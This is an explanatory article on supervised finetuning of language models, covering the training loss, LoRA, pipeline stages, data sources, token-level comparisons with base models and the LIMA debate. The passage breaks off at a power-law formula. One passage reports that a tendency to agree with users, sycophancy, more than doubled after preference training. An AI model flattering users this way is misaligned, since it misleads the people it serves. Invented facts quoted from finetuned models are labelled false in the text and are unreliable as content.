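# Supervised finetuning of language models: how training on example answers shapes response style, and why it can leave models inventing facts

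## What does supervised finetuning do to a language model?

In supervised finetuning (SFT), developers train a pretrained language model further on inputs paired with example answers, so that it learns to answer like the examples. Pretraining is the much longer stage before this, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in large collections of text. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model. When the inputs are instructions or questions, as they are for chat assistants, SFT is usually called instruction tuning.

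After supervised finetuning, a language model responds to a text instead of continuing it. Researchers disagree about how much else changes. Some hold that knowledge and ability come almost entirely from pretraining and that finetuning mainly selects a format and style, a view called the superficial alignment hypothesis. Others have found that finetuning can lead a model to state false things as fact, even when every answer in its training data was correct.

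### From continuing a text to answering it

A base model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software picks one, appends it to the text and repeats. This procedure doesn't favor answers over other plausible text. Given the question "What is the capital of Peru?", the model may well continue with "Lima", but it could also continue with "What is the capital of Chile?", because worksheets print questions in lists. Yoav Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, adds that it could comment on the question's importance. Fortune (2022) reported that a user who asked GPT-3, a large model from OpenAI, to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old might get back more requests of the same sort.

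OpenAI explained in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 could fail to do what users asked because it was trained to predict the next word of internet text. Skilled users could work around this by starting a prompt with a few solved questions, which made an answer the most likely text to follow the next question. Most people just want to ask their question, and supervised finetuning makes the model answer by default.

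### Training pairs and chat templates

Each SFT example pairs an input with a target, which is the answer the model trains to reproduce. The input may be a single question. In a longer conversation, the input is everything said so far, and the target is the assistant's next reply.

The model reads a conversation as a single string of tokens, so developers use a chat template to show where the user stops and the assistant begins. The template wraps each message in fixed markers that give the speaker's role. Some templates use special tokens as markers. The template for Alpaca, an instruction dataset from Stanford, uses plain headings such as "Instruction". According to *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026), training on Alpaca usually involves adding an end-of-text marker after the response and including it in what the model must predict. Learning to predict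 this marker teaches the finetuned model to stop.

The choice of template has some effect on results. In *Tülu 3*, a report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) tried five templates on an early version of their data. Average benchmark scores ranged from 51.6 to 53.0. By comparison, changing only the random seed moved the score of their final 8-billion-parameter SFT model by 0.3 points. The best template replaced the line break after each assistant message with an end marker, but the team didn't use it because they wanted to avoid inconsistencies with later training stages.

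### The loss

Training adjusts the model's weights to lower a number, the loss. For a pair with input $x$ and target tokens $y_1, \ldots, y_T$, the loss is

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

where $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model, with its current weights $\theta$, gives to each target token after reading the input and the earlier target tokens. A token with probability 1 costs nothing. The cost grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

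The sum usually covers only the target tokens. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), a study of open instruction datasets, multiplies the term for each target token by one and the term for each input token by zero, which is called masking. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), this is done because the model's job is to write the reply, and training it to predict the user's question wastes effort and can lead it to memorise prompts. Apart from the mask, the objective is the same as in pretraining. For example, the SFT stage in *Accurate, Interdisciplinary and Transparent Structure-property Understanding with Deep Native Structural Reasoning* (2026) keeps next-token prediction and changes only which tokens count toward the sum.

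Suppose a target answer has three tokens, to which the model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9. The loss for each token is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, so the losses are 0.69, 1.61 and 0.11 nats. They total 2.41 and average about 0.80. If a round of training raises the middle token's probability from 0.2 to 0.6, that token's loss drops to 0.51 and the average to 0.44. The model doesn't have to generate the answer by itself during this training. When it predicts the second token, it is given the correct first token, even though it would have written a different one half the time on its own.

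The model gives each candidate token a raw score, then converts the scores into probabilities. Training pushes the correct token's score up in proportion to one minus the token's probability. In the example, this gives 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1, so the least expected token gets the strongest push. In an answer about an obscure subject, that token is quite often the name or the date.

Training on the sum of the token losses can produce a different model from training on their average. Suppose a batch holds one answer of 10 tokens and another of 1,000. Averaging over all 1,010 tokens gives each token equal weight. Averaging within each answer first, and then across the two, gives a token in the short answer a hundred times the weight of a token in the long one. Lambert and colleagues noticed the problem when models trained with their own code scored worse than models trained elsewhere. They traced most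 of the gap to how a widely used software library averaged the loss, and switched to summing it.

### What the loss leaves out

The loss compares tokens, so it rewards the exact wording of the target. If the target is "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and the model gives a higher probability to "Canberra is Australia's capital", the loss penalizes the difference from the first word on, even though both sentences mean the same thing. Goldberg finds this argument against supervised training intuitive but not very convincing, because such training works well in practice. With many varied examples, the model presumably learns what the targets have in common.

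A more serious omission is that the formula doesn't measure whether the target is true. If the target said "Sydney" instead of "Canberra", the formula would not change. A model that gave both names the same probability would incur the same loss with either target, and training would push it towards whichever name the target contained. Whether training favours true answers therefore depends on the people or programs that write the targets.

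The formula also contains no term for whether the model knew the fact. Suppose one base model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.9 because it saw the fact many times in pretraining, while another gives it 0.001. The loss on that token is 0.11 nats for the first model and 6.9 for the second, so training pushes the second harder towards the name. An honest "I don't know" would not lower the loss, since those words are not in the target. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) describes factual training examples as carrying two intertwined signals, one that teaches the model how to answer and one that requires it to produce particular facts. The argument that imitation itself teaches fabrication starts from the loss's inability to separate these signals.

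SFT is a form of behaviour cloning, which is the older name in robotics and game-playing research for learning by copying recorded demonstrations. In SFT, the demonstrations are written answers.

### Full finetuning and LoRA

The loss sets the training objective, but developers must also choose which weights to update. Full finetuning updates all of them, which takes a lot of memory because the training software stores extra numbers for each one.

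LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is the common way to finetune a model with fewer computing resources. It freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices beside them. If a layer multiplies its input by a matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, LoRA uses $W + BA$ instead, where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and the rank $r$ is a small number. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full finetuning adjusts about 16.8 million weights, while LoRA with a rank of 8 adjusts 65,536, or 0.4 per cent of that. After training, developers can add $BA$ into $W$, so the finished model runs no slower than before.

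Training only a few of a model's weights can still noticeably change its behaviour, including its recall of facts it already knew. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) finetuned a small model on a mixture of facts it knew and facts it did not, then tested it on other facts it had known beforehand. The model answered 78 per cent correctly after full finetuning, and between 78 and 84 per cent after LoRA at various ranks or several other ways of restraining the weights. These results come from one experimental setting, with short factual questions.

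### The order of training stages

SFT is usually one of several training stages. The now familiar sequence took shape with InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The researchers first finetuned GPT-3 on answers written by hired labelers, using about 13,000 prompts. Labelers then ranked alternative outputs from the model, and the researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict those rankings. Finally, they used reinforcement learning (RL), in which the language model writes its own answers and training makes those the reward model scores highly more likely.

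Newer pipelines often split the training after SFT into two stages. Tülu 3 first goes through direct preference optimization (DPO), a form of preference training that learns directly from pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model. It then goes through RL on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics problems, where it earns a reward only for a correct answer. Olmo 3, a later model family from the same institute, follows the same order.

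| Stage | What the model trains on | Olmo 3's version |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | running text | up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then two shorter stages on selected data and long documents |
| SFT | inputs with target answers | a dataset named Dolci Instruct SFT |
| Preference training | pairs of better and worse answers | DPO |
| Reinforcement learning | scores for the model's own answers | largely rewards for verifiably correct answers |

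Pretraining takes far more time and compute than the stages that follow it. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that base training of their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 47 days and everything after it took about nine, much of that spent on repeated runs to find good settings. For Lambert and colleagues, SFT of an 8-billion-parameter model took six hours on 32 graphics processors. OpenAI reported that all of InstructGPT's additional training used less than 2 per cent of the compute and data of pretraining, and took this as a reason to think that the additional training "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had.

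This order is a convention that developers don't always follow. Ettinger and colleagues also released a variant of Olmo 3 that skips SFT and goes directly from the base model to RL. Their chat model goes through SFT twice, first on examples with long written-out reasoning and then on short direct answers, because the first round improved the final scores. They also deliberately included instructions and reasoning traces in the later part of Olmo 3's base training. Comparing a recent base model with its finetuned version may therefore understate the effect of training on instructions.

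Both teams published a copy of the model after every stage, so outsiders can trace a habit to the stage that produced it. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) traced the tendency to agree with users this way and found that it more than doubled after DPO in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. A fault in a finished chat model may therefore come from a stage other than SFT.

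### Where the example answers come from

Instruction tuning began around 2021, when several groups rewrote existing benchmarks for translation, classification, question answering and other language tasks as instructions with answers. The resulting collections included T0 and Google's FLAN. Another, Natural Instructions, took its wording from the guidelines that benchmark developers had written for crowdworkers, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). In this early work, researchers consistently found that training a model on many tasks also improved its performance on tasks left out of the training.

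InstructGPT took most of its prompts from people trying out OpenAI's models instead of from benchmarks. Nearly half of these prompts (45.6 per cent) asked for open-ended writing, while 3.5 per cent asked for classification. When Ouyang and colleagues finetuned GPT-3 on FLAN and on T0, both versions did slightly worse on prompts like these than the version finetuned on labelers' answers.

Human answers are slow and expensive to collect, so developers began using other models to write them. Stanford's Alpaca was trained on data generated by GPT-3.5, a larger model that had itself been instruction-tuned. Large open datasets now mix human and model answers. For Tülu 3, the team kept existing answers by humans or leading models and had GPT-4o write most of the missing ones. For Olmo 3's chat data, the team replaced older answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones from GPT-4.1. The facts in a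 target answer therefore often come from another, usually larger, model.

Sizes vary just as widely:

| SFT data | Number of examples or prompts | Main source of answers |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | about 13,000 | hired labelers |
| Tülu 3 (2024) | 939,344 | people and other models |
| Dolci Instruct, for Olmo 3 (2025) | 2,152,112 | largely other models |
| OASST1, English first turns, in a 2026 study | 3,468 | volunteers |

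The last row is the set Becker and colleagues used, which contains the first exchange from each English conversation in OASST1, a collection written by volunteers. Dolci Instruct is about 620 times larger and includes, besides chat, about 310,000 reasoning problems and 228,000 examples of using software tools. Small sets suit experiments in which researchers must inspect or rewrite every claim in every answer, but Becker and colleagues want their findings tested on larger mixtures. More data does not improve every score. As Lambert and colleagues trained on larger shares of the Tülu 3 data, average scores kept rising, but the score on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, fell.

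### Kinds of hallucination

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. The term covers errors with different causes. Fabrication is an invented answer to a question whose answer the model never knew. For example, a small model asked for the birthplace of a chemist who appears nowhere in its pretraining text may confidently name a town. Factual forgetting is a wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly before finetuning. Kaplan and colleagues give the example of a model that learned from finetuning that Bergadena, an invented city, is in Greece, and then began to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan.

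A finetuned model may give a wrong answer because it never knew the fact and made one up, or because it forgot a fact the base model knew. If it never knew the fact, it should have abstained, that is, declined to answer for lack of knowledge. If it forgot the fact, teaching it to say "I don't know" would only hide the loss, when it should have retained the fact. The wrong answer alone doesn't show which happened, so one has to know what the base model could do. Kaplan and colleagues therefore asked the base model each question 20 times before finetuning, with different worked examples in the prompt, and kept only the facts it got right every time or never.

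Published figures on hallucination depend on how each paper defines the word. Kaplan and colleagues use it only for forgetting, while Becker and colleagues count any generated claim that contradicts real-world facts, whether or not the model knew those facts earlier.

Contradicting a supplied document is a separate error from getting facts about the world wrong. If a user pastes in a company report that gives a profit of 4 million and the model's summary gives 5 million, the summary misstates the report, and the mistake has little to do with what facts the model has learned. A summary can also be factually correct but unfaithful to the document, for example when the model corrects an outdated population figure.

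This distinction resolves an apparent contradiction in the evidence. Ouyang and colleagues found that on tasks such as summarisation, where the answer should contain only what the input contains, InstructGPT made up information in 21 per cent of cases, against 41 per cent for GPT-3. Models with SFT alone also did better than base models. A reader of Goldberg's essay cited these results to dispute that SFT causes hallucination at all. The results are good evidence that finetuning can teach a model to stick to a text it is given, but they don't measure how often a model invents facts when it has to answer from its weights alone.

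## Which parts of an answer does finetuning change?

Finetuning mainly changes an answer's opening, length and presentation. At most positions, the base model would pick the same next token as the finetuned model if given the answer so far. Researchers disagree about how much this overlap means, because one different token can change everything that follows.

### Comparing two models token by token

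Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared base models with tuned models built from them. Their method has three steps:

1. The tuned model answers a question, writing its most probable token each time.
2. At each position, the base model reads the question and the tuned model's answer up to that point, then ranks every token that could come next.
3. The researchers look up the tuned model's token in that ranking. They call the position unshifted if the token ranks first, marginal if it ranks second or third, and shifted if it ranks lower.

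Suppose a tuned model answers the question "Who wrote Frankenstein?" with "Great question! Mary Shelley wrote Frankenstein, published in 1818." The base model's rankings might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Tokens | Rank in the base model's list | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Great | 140 | shifted |
| question / ! | 1 each | unshifted |
| Mary / Shelley / wrote / Frankenstein | 1 each | unshifted |
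| , | 2 | marginal |
| published | 3 | marginal |
| in / 1818 / . | 1 each | unshifted |

Nine of the twelve tokens are unshifted, two are marginal and only "Great" is shifted. The base model would probably not have opened with a compliment, but given one, it ranks the right name as the most likely next token.

Lin and colleagues ran this test on 1,000 questions with the base model Llama-2-7B and its chat version. On average, 77.7 per cent of the chat model's tokens were the base model's first choice, and 92.2 per cent were among its top three. The chat model had gone through RL on human preferences as well as SFT, so these figures don't isolate the effect of SFT. The team also tested two models that had only SFT: Vicuna-7B, built on Llama-2, and Mistral-7B-Instruct, built on Mistral-7B. They reported that 5 to 7 per cent of tokens shifted in all three pairs, although the 92.2 per cent figure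 implies 7.8 per cent for the Llama-2 chat model.

Most of the shifted tokens were stylistic. Some opened an answer politely ("Thank", "Hello", "Of course"), and others began a list ("Here are some", or the "1" of a numbered list). Words such as "However", "sorry" and "cannot" introduced warnings and refusals, and "Remember" introduced a closing reminder. In an answer about the Chihuahua, the breed's name and most of the details about its weight and length were unshifted tokens. Lin and colleagues took this as direct support for the superficial alignment hypothesis.

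The differences also shrank as an answer went on. After roughly the first five tokens, the tuned model's chosen token ranked on average among the base model's top five. Near the end of long answers, the base model often gave that token a probability close to 1.

Part of this fading comes from the design of the test, because the base model never has to write the answer itself. By the hundredth token, its context contains a polite, orderly, relevant answer, which it is likely to continue in the same manner. The test therefore measures whether the base model can continue a good answer, which is easier than producing one. Ranks also hide differences in confidence. If the base model gives a token a probability of 0.3 and the tuned model gives it 0.99, the position counts as unshifted as long as the base model gives no other token a higher probability.

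### LoRA, full finetuning and reinforcement learning

How far the changes spread depends on the kind of training. In *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) applied Lin's test to models they had finetuned themselves, without preference training or RL. They compared LoRA with full finetuning, using base models of 1.3 to 70 billion parameters and instruction datasets of 1,000 to 326,000 examples.

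They measured the gap between base and tuned models with KL divergence, which is zero when two models assign identical probabilities and grows as the probabilities move further apart. In one set of runs with Llama-2-7B, LoRA produced a divergence of 0.48 over the first 5 per cent of each sentence and 0.13 over the rest. Full finetuning produced 1.08 and 0.59. So LoRA mostly changed how sentences began, and the words it shifted were largely ones like "However" and "typically". Full finetuning shifted all kinds of words throughout the sentence. Larger models shifted less under both methods.

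GPT-4 scored the LoRA models on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and the scores barely changed when the training dataset grew 52-fold or even 326-fold. A LoRA model trained on 1,000 general examples scored higher on factuality and usefulness than a fully finetuned model trained on 326,000, and did better on medical questions than a model fully finetuned on 52,000 medical examples. Ghosh and colleagues concluded that LoRA leaves the model relying on what it learned in pretraining, while full finetuning damages that knowledge.

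Their results support a conclusion only about the datasets and settings they tried. They used the same learning rate, which sets the size of each update, for both methods, so LoRA may have done less damage partly because it changed the models less. Meta's own chat version of Llama-2-7B also outscored every model they trained. They attributed this to RL or to a larger and better instruction dataset. If either explanation is right, extensive tuning does not have to make answers worse.

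SFT appears to change more tokens than RL does. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team used problems from a mathematics competition to compare base and tuned models by the probabilities they gave to tokens instead of by how they ranked them. One RL-trained version of a 32-billion-parameter model matched the base model almost exactly at more than 83 per cent of positions, and another did so at more than 98 per cent. SFT changed many more positions, and the changes were spread through the whole response. This is probably because SFT trains a model on text from another writer, while RL trains it on its own answers.

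### Habits and phrases copied from the training answers

A finetuned model learns general patterns from its target answers as well as individual words. Ghosh and colleagues found that models trained on longer answers wrote longer answers. They looked closely at LIMA, a set of 1,000 examples with long, expert answers taken largely from online forums. After full finetuning on it, Llama-2-7B gave long answers even on subjects it had learned little about. When asked what Einstein worked on after general relativity, it listed papers with invented titles, including one on the quantum theory of the zinc atom. When asked whether stainless steel can be magnetic, it correctly answered yes, then added false claims about magnetised screws.

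To test whether length was to blame, the team had GPT-4 shorten the LIMA answers and trained a second model on the short versions. Four expert evaluators then compared the two models' answers:

| Evaluators' judgement | Share of comparisons |
|---|---|
| Both accurate, longer answer better | 11.5% |
| Both accurate, but with different information | about 17% |
| Both completely inaccurate | 21.5% |
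| Only the model trained on long answers invented facts, to extend its answer | 32.5% |
| Only the model trained on long answers got the core facts wrong | 18% |

In about half the comparisons, then, only the model trained on long answers made things up. The evaluators had no category for the reverse case, but the paper contains an example. Asked why Apollo 13 failed, the model trained on short answers claimed that the spacecraft crashed into the water and left its crew paralysed, while the model trained on long answers gave the correct cause, a ruptured oxygen tank. These comparisons show that training on long answers can encourage a model to pad its own with invented facts, but they probably overstate the benefit of shortening the training answers.

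The style of the targets can also change the substance of an answer. When asked why expensive restaurants serve small portions, the model trained on long answers said that the restaurants care about quality over quantity, while the model trained on short answers said that they want customers to order more. Neither answer is absurd, but the developers' choice of dataset would change a user's view of restaurants.

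Ghosh and colleagues also traced false statements back to particular training examples. A model trained on Dolly, a set of 15,000 human-written examples, claimed that the longest English word was "Hooptown U.S.A." and the shortest was "atom". The first phrase came from a training answer about Spokane, a city described there as hosting the world's largest basketball tournament. The second came from an answer that mentioned atoms as something very small. The base model had the right answer, so this is a case of factual forgetting.

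The four evaluators marked phrases in the models' answers that were false or useless to the person asking, then searched the training data for examples that could have supplied them. They judged that 87 per cent of 1,000 such phrases from fully finetuned models came from training examples about similar concepts, compared with 13.9 per cent of 500 phrases from LoRA models. These figures depend on people judging which example a phrase came from. A firmer test would be to remove the suspected examples, retrain the model and see whether the error disappears. The team reworded some questions to avoid the concept they suspected, and in at least one case the model then answered correctly.

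A simpler search in the same study found that about 81 per cent of the words that began with a shifted token also appeared somewhere in the instruction data. This overlap alone doesn't show copying, since any large collection of English text contains most common words.

Longer answers can also make tuned models appear to copy the user's grammar. Eberstadt (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap*, analysed data released by Blevins and colleagues, in which eight pairs of base and tuned models replied to messages from human conversations. The tuned models' replies shared more grammatical patterns with the messages they answered, but they also contained more grammatical structure overall, which made chance matches more likely. After accounting for this, Eberstadt found that the odds of a tuned model reusing a given pattern were about 40 per cent lower than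 for its base model.

### Fewer plausible continuations

Finetuning also makes a model's answers to the same question more alike. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured this with the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens a model has at each step. For an answer of $N$ tokens, it is

$$B = \exp\left(\frac{H}{N}\right)$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the whole answer, a measure of how uncertain the model's choices are. A model that always chose evenly among four tokens would have a branching factor of 4. One that always gave one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1 would have a branching factor of about 1.4.

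The researchers sampled 50 answers to each prompt from Llama-2 and Llama-3 models. The tuned models' branching factors were typically two to five times lower than those of their base models. The gap was widest at the start of an answer, where the branching factor could fall from 12 to 1.2, leaving the tuned model with hardly more than one way to begin.

This makes tuned models less sensitive to how software picks tokens. Yang and colleagues gave models science and mathematics questions, first with strict settings and then with looser ones that allowed more unlikely tokens. The accuracy of the base Llama-3-70B model fell from 78.0 to 63.5 per cent, while that of its tuned version fell only from 78.5 to 75.9. Tuning gave less protection to the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, whose base model lost 17 points and whose tuned version lost 12.5.

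SFT accounts for much of the narrowing, but not always most of it. Yang and colleagues measured OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, on story writing after each stage of training. SFT cut the branching factor by 42.3 per cent and DPO by 20.5 per cent in the 7-billion-parameter model, but in the 13-billion-parameter model SFT cut it by 14.9 per cent and DPO by 25.6 per cent. In another publicly released set of models, SFT lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and either DPO or a common form of RL then lowered it to 2.17.

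Variety can fall without every aspect of style becoming more extreme. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) measured how far models' style departs from a reference and found no statistically significant increase after tuning in any of four model pairs. The average departure rose in three of the four, though, and in one it rose thirteenfold. The scores seem to vary too much for this test to rule out a real effect.

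The base model still has the variety that finetuning removes. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Yang, 2026) describes a system that switches between a base model and its tuned version from token to token. The system balanced variety and quality better than a single model did.

### How a few tokens can redirect an answer

Yang and colleagues suspected that tuning narrows a model's output mainly by changing a few early words. They tested this with a technique called nudging. The base model Llama-3-70B wrote most of each answer. Whenever it gave no next token a high probability, the much smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct supplied one word before the base model continued.

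Most of these nudges came early in the answer, and the base model's branching factor dropped towards the range typical of tuned models. The helper was much smaller than the model it steered, so its abilities are unlikely to explain the result. Yang and colleagues concluded that the base model could already produce these narrow, predictable continuations, and that a few stylistic words, such as "Sure", were enough to start one. But the experiment doesn't fully separate style from content, because the helper supplied words wherever the base model was uncertain, and some of those words may have added information.

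A separate experiment shows why early words have such lasting effects. Branching factors tend to fall as an answer goes on, even in base models and even when the prompt is a string of random characters. When Yang and colleagues replaced the beginning of a text with random tokens, the branching factor jumped and then fell again as the model continued. The text a model has already written narrows what it is likely to write next, whether or not the model has been finetuned. Finetuning lowers the initial branching factor and makes the early drop steeper.

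Finetuning may therefore change an answer substantially even when it shifts few tokens. Suppose a user asks for help with a dangerous experiment. A tuned model begins with "Sorry" and explains the danger in a 200-token answer, while the base model would have begun with "Sure" and given instructions. Given "Sorry" as the first token, the base model may predict every later token of the refusal. The test would then count one shifted token in 200, or 0.5 per cent, although the two answers would have opposite consequences.

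*Sparse but Critical*, a paper from the Qwen team, tested this directly, although with RL instead of SFT. As a base model worked through mathematics problems, the team replaced a small fraction of its tokens with the RL-trained model's choices. The base model's accuracy gradually rose to the RL model's as more tokens were replaced. Replacing a similarly small number of the RL model's tokens with the base model's choices wiped out the gains from training. It is less certain that a few of the tokens shifted by SFT matter as much, because SFT spreads its changes more widely.

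The same study gives a reason to distrust lists of stylistic words, because a word's effect depends on where it occurs. "The" was one of the most common tokens at positions where the base and RL models differed sharply, even though the models agreed almost everywhere else it appeared. "However" may be a mannerism in one answer and mark a change of conclusion in another.

The ranking test also doesn't measure whether a token is factually correct. Suppose someone asks who wrote an obscure novel, and neither model has learned the author's name. The finetuned model starts with "The author is", whereas the base model might have continued with another question. After those three words, both models may rank the same plausible but wrong name highest. The invented name would then count as unshifted, even though finetuning produced the opening that led to it.

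### Changes inside the model

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer updates an internal representation, a long list of numbers for each token, and the model uses the last layer's output to score possible next tokens. In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) looked for the layers that SFT changes most. They used Mistral-7B and OLMo 2 models of 1 to 32 billion parameters that had gone through SFT but no later preference training or RL.

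Finetuning changed the early and middle layers little and the final layers most. In the 32-billion-parameter model, a similarity score between the base and SFT representations stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56, then fell to about 0.94 in the last layer. A score of 1 means the two have the same structure, so 0.94 is still high. The weights also changed more in the upper layers. This fits the token-level findings, since the final layers are closest to the choice of words.

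The best layers to train may differ from those that change most. When Zhao and colleagues applied LoRA only to the middle layers of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, the model solved 37.5 per cent of school mathematics problems in a test, against 28 per cent with LoRA on every layer. Training only the bottom or top fifth of the layers gave worse results. The researchers suggest that new information overwrites old features in the final layers but combines with existing knowledge in the middle ones. The mathematics scores are only indirect evidence for this, and a method that improves calculation may not be the best for teaching a conversational style.

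A tuned model's habits may already exist in its base model. In *From Geometry to Behavior*, Xu (2026) investigated this for one habit, explaining things by analogy, in seven pairs of base and tuned models. Xu asked each model for technical explanations and, in matching prompts, for analogies, then averaged the model's internal representations for each group of prompts. The difference between the two averages is a direction in the model's internal space. Adding this direction to the representations while the model writes, a technique known as steering, should make analogies more likely.

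Xu could extract this direction from every base model, but that alone means little, since the averages of almost any two groups of prompts will differ. Steering is a stronger test. Xu had another language model rate the steered answers from 1 to 5 for analogy, fluency and relevance to the question, and combined the three ratings:

| Model family | Base models | Tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 (three sizes) | 1.36–1.88 | 3.52–3.90 |
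| Llama-3.1 (one size) | 2.35 | 3.12 |
| Qwen-2.5 (three sizes) | 2.57–3.05 | 3.14–3.23 |

Adding the direction had almost no useful effect in the Gemma-2 base models, but in the Qwen-2.5 base models it worked nearly as well as in the tuned versions. Xu attributes the difference to pretraining, where Qwen-2.5's developers included instruction data and Gemma-2's did not. On this account, exposure to instructions gradually makes an existing habit easier to trigger.

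Tuning also changed the direction itself, much more in Gemma-2 than in Qwen-2.5. On a scale where 1 means that two directions are identical, the base and tuned versions scored 0.37 to 0.66 in Gemma-2 and 0.94 to 0.97 in Qwen-2.5. Tuning seems to have changed how Gemma-2 represents the habit, as well as making it usable. The Gemma-2 base models scored only about 1.2 out of 5 for answering the question at all, so their poor results may partly reflect a general inability to follow instructions. Xu has so far tested only analogies, and other habits, such as formality or hedging, may develop differently.

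## Does finetuning teach anything beyond style?

Finetuning does teach more than style, though often less than the improvement in a model's answers suggests. Training on enough examples of one kind of task makes a model more accurate at it, and finetuning can also teach new facts. But base models already have much of the ability that finetuned models show, and researchers disagree about how to tell a new skill from an old one that has become easier to use.

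### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that a model gains its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pretraining, and that alignment, their word for the training that follows, teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis. The internet contains many kinds of answer, from forum jokes to encyclopedia articles, and on this view finetuning mostly teaches the model which kind to give. They reasoned that if finetuning mostly teaches style, a rather small set of examples should be enough.

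People often discuss the hypothesis as a single claim. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, split it into roughly these three:

- Finetuning adds no new facts.
- Finetuning adds no new skills.
- A few examples are enough to bring a model to its best performance on a task.

Any of these claims could be true while the others are false. A model might learn a new fact from a handful of examples, or need 100,000 examples to reliably use a skill it already had. The original wording is also looser than the list, since "almost entirely" allows for some learning after pretraining.

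### LIMA's thousand examples

To test the corollary, Zhou and colleagues finetuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on 1,000 examples, without preference training or reinforcement learning. They took 750 examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, wrote 200 themselves and drew 50 from an existing instruction dataset. The prompts covered many subjects, but the answers were all meant to sound like a helpful assistant. The team called the model LIMA, short for "Less Is More for Alignment".

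Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with answers collected from other models in April 2023. They preferred LIMA's answer or found neither significantly better in 43 per cent of comparisons with GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The figure was 58 per cent against Google's Bard and 65 per cent against DaVinci003, an older OpenAI model trained with human feedback. LIMA also did better than a model of the same size trained on 52,000 Alpaca examples. Zhou and colleagues concluded that the results strongly supported their hypothesis.

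They also varied the training data for a 7-billion-parameter model and had ChatGPT rate the answers from 1 to 6. Using up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples did not improve the ratings, but filtering the examples for quality raised them by half a point. In another test, adding just 30 conversations to LIMA's training data raised the share of excellent replies in longer chats from 45.2 to 76.1 per cent. The researchers argued that so few examples must have drawn out a conversational ability the base model already had. This is plausible, although the test covered only ten conversations.

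### Objections to the LIMA experiment

A forum post, *MetaAI: less is less for alignment*, objected that "equal or better" made LIMA look closer to its rivals than it was. Its author separated the ties from the wins, then estimated how often raters would have preferred LIMA if they had been forced to choose:

| Rival | LIMA better | Neither significantly better | Rival better | Estimated preference for LIMA without ties |
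|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | 53% | 21% | 26% | 64% |
| DaVinci003 | 44% | 21% | 35% | 54% |
| Bard | 33% | 25% | 42% | 45% |
| Claude | 24% | 22% | 54% | 34% |
| GPT-4 | 18% | 25% | 57% | 29% |

The last column assumes that raters' preferences follow a bell curve. Discarding the ties instead would give LIMA a win rate of 24 per cent against GPT-4. By either method, raters usually preferred GPT-4.

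The test prompts were also narrow. Members of the research team wrote 230 of the 300, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledged that the training and test prompts shared features because the people writing them had been in contact. They ran no standard benchmarks of knowledge, coding or truthfulness. They tested LIMA on 30 sensitive prompts, and it answered 80 per cent of them safely, but they didn't test the rival models on the same prompts.

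The forum post also questioned whether answers that are "often not worse" show that a model is "aligned". Suppose a chatbot gives slightly better answers than its rival nine times out of ten but abuses the user the tenth time. It would win most comparisons, but few developers would release it.

Some readers thought the post went too far. One replied that many benchmarks contain errors or leak into training data, so human ratings may be more informative, and that GPT-4 was a very demanding comparison. Another pointed out that tests of general knowledge measure abilities that alignment training rarely improves, as the hypothesis itself would predict. So the objections weaken LIMA's evidence but don't show that the hypothesis is false. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) makes the more limited criticism that such experiments show superficial methods can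 align a model to some degree, but don't measure how much of alignment is superficial.

### More examples and higher accuracy

Raghavendra and colleagues replaced preference ratings with tasks that have right answers. They finetuned Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral base models on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, instruction following or multihop questions, which require a model to combine several facts. Accuracy rose with the number of examples according to a power law:

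$$P = aD^{1/b}$$

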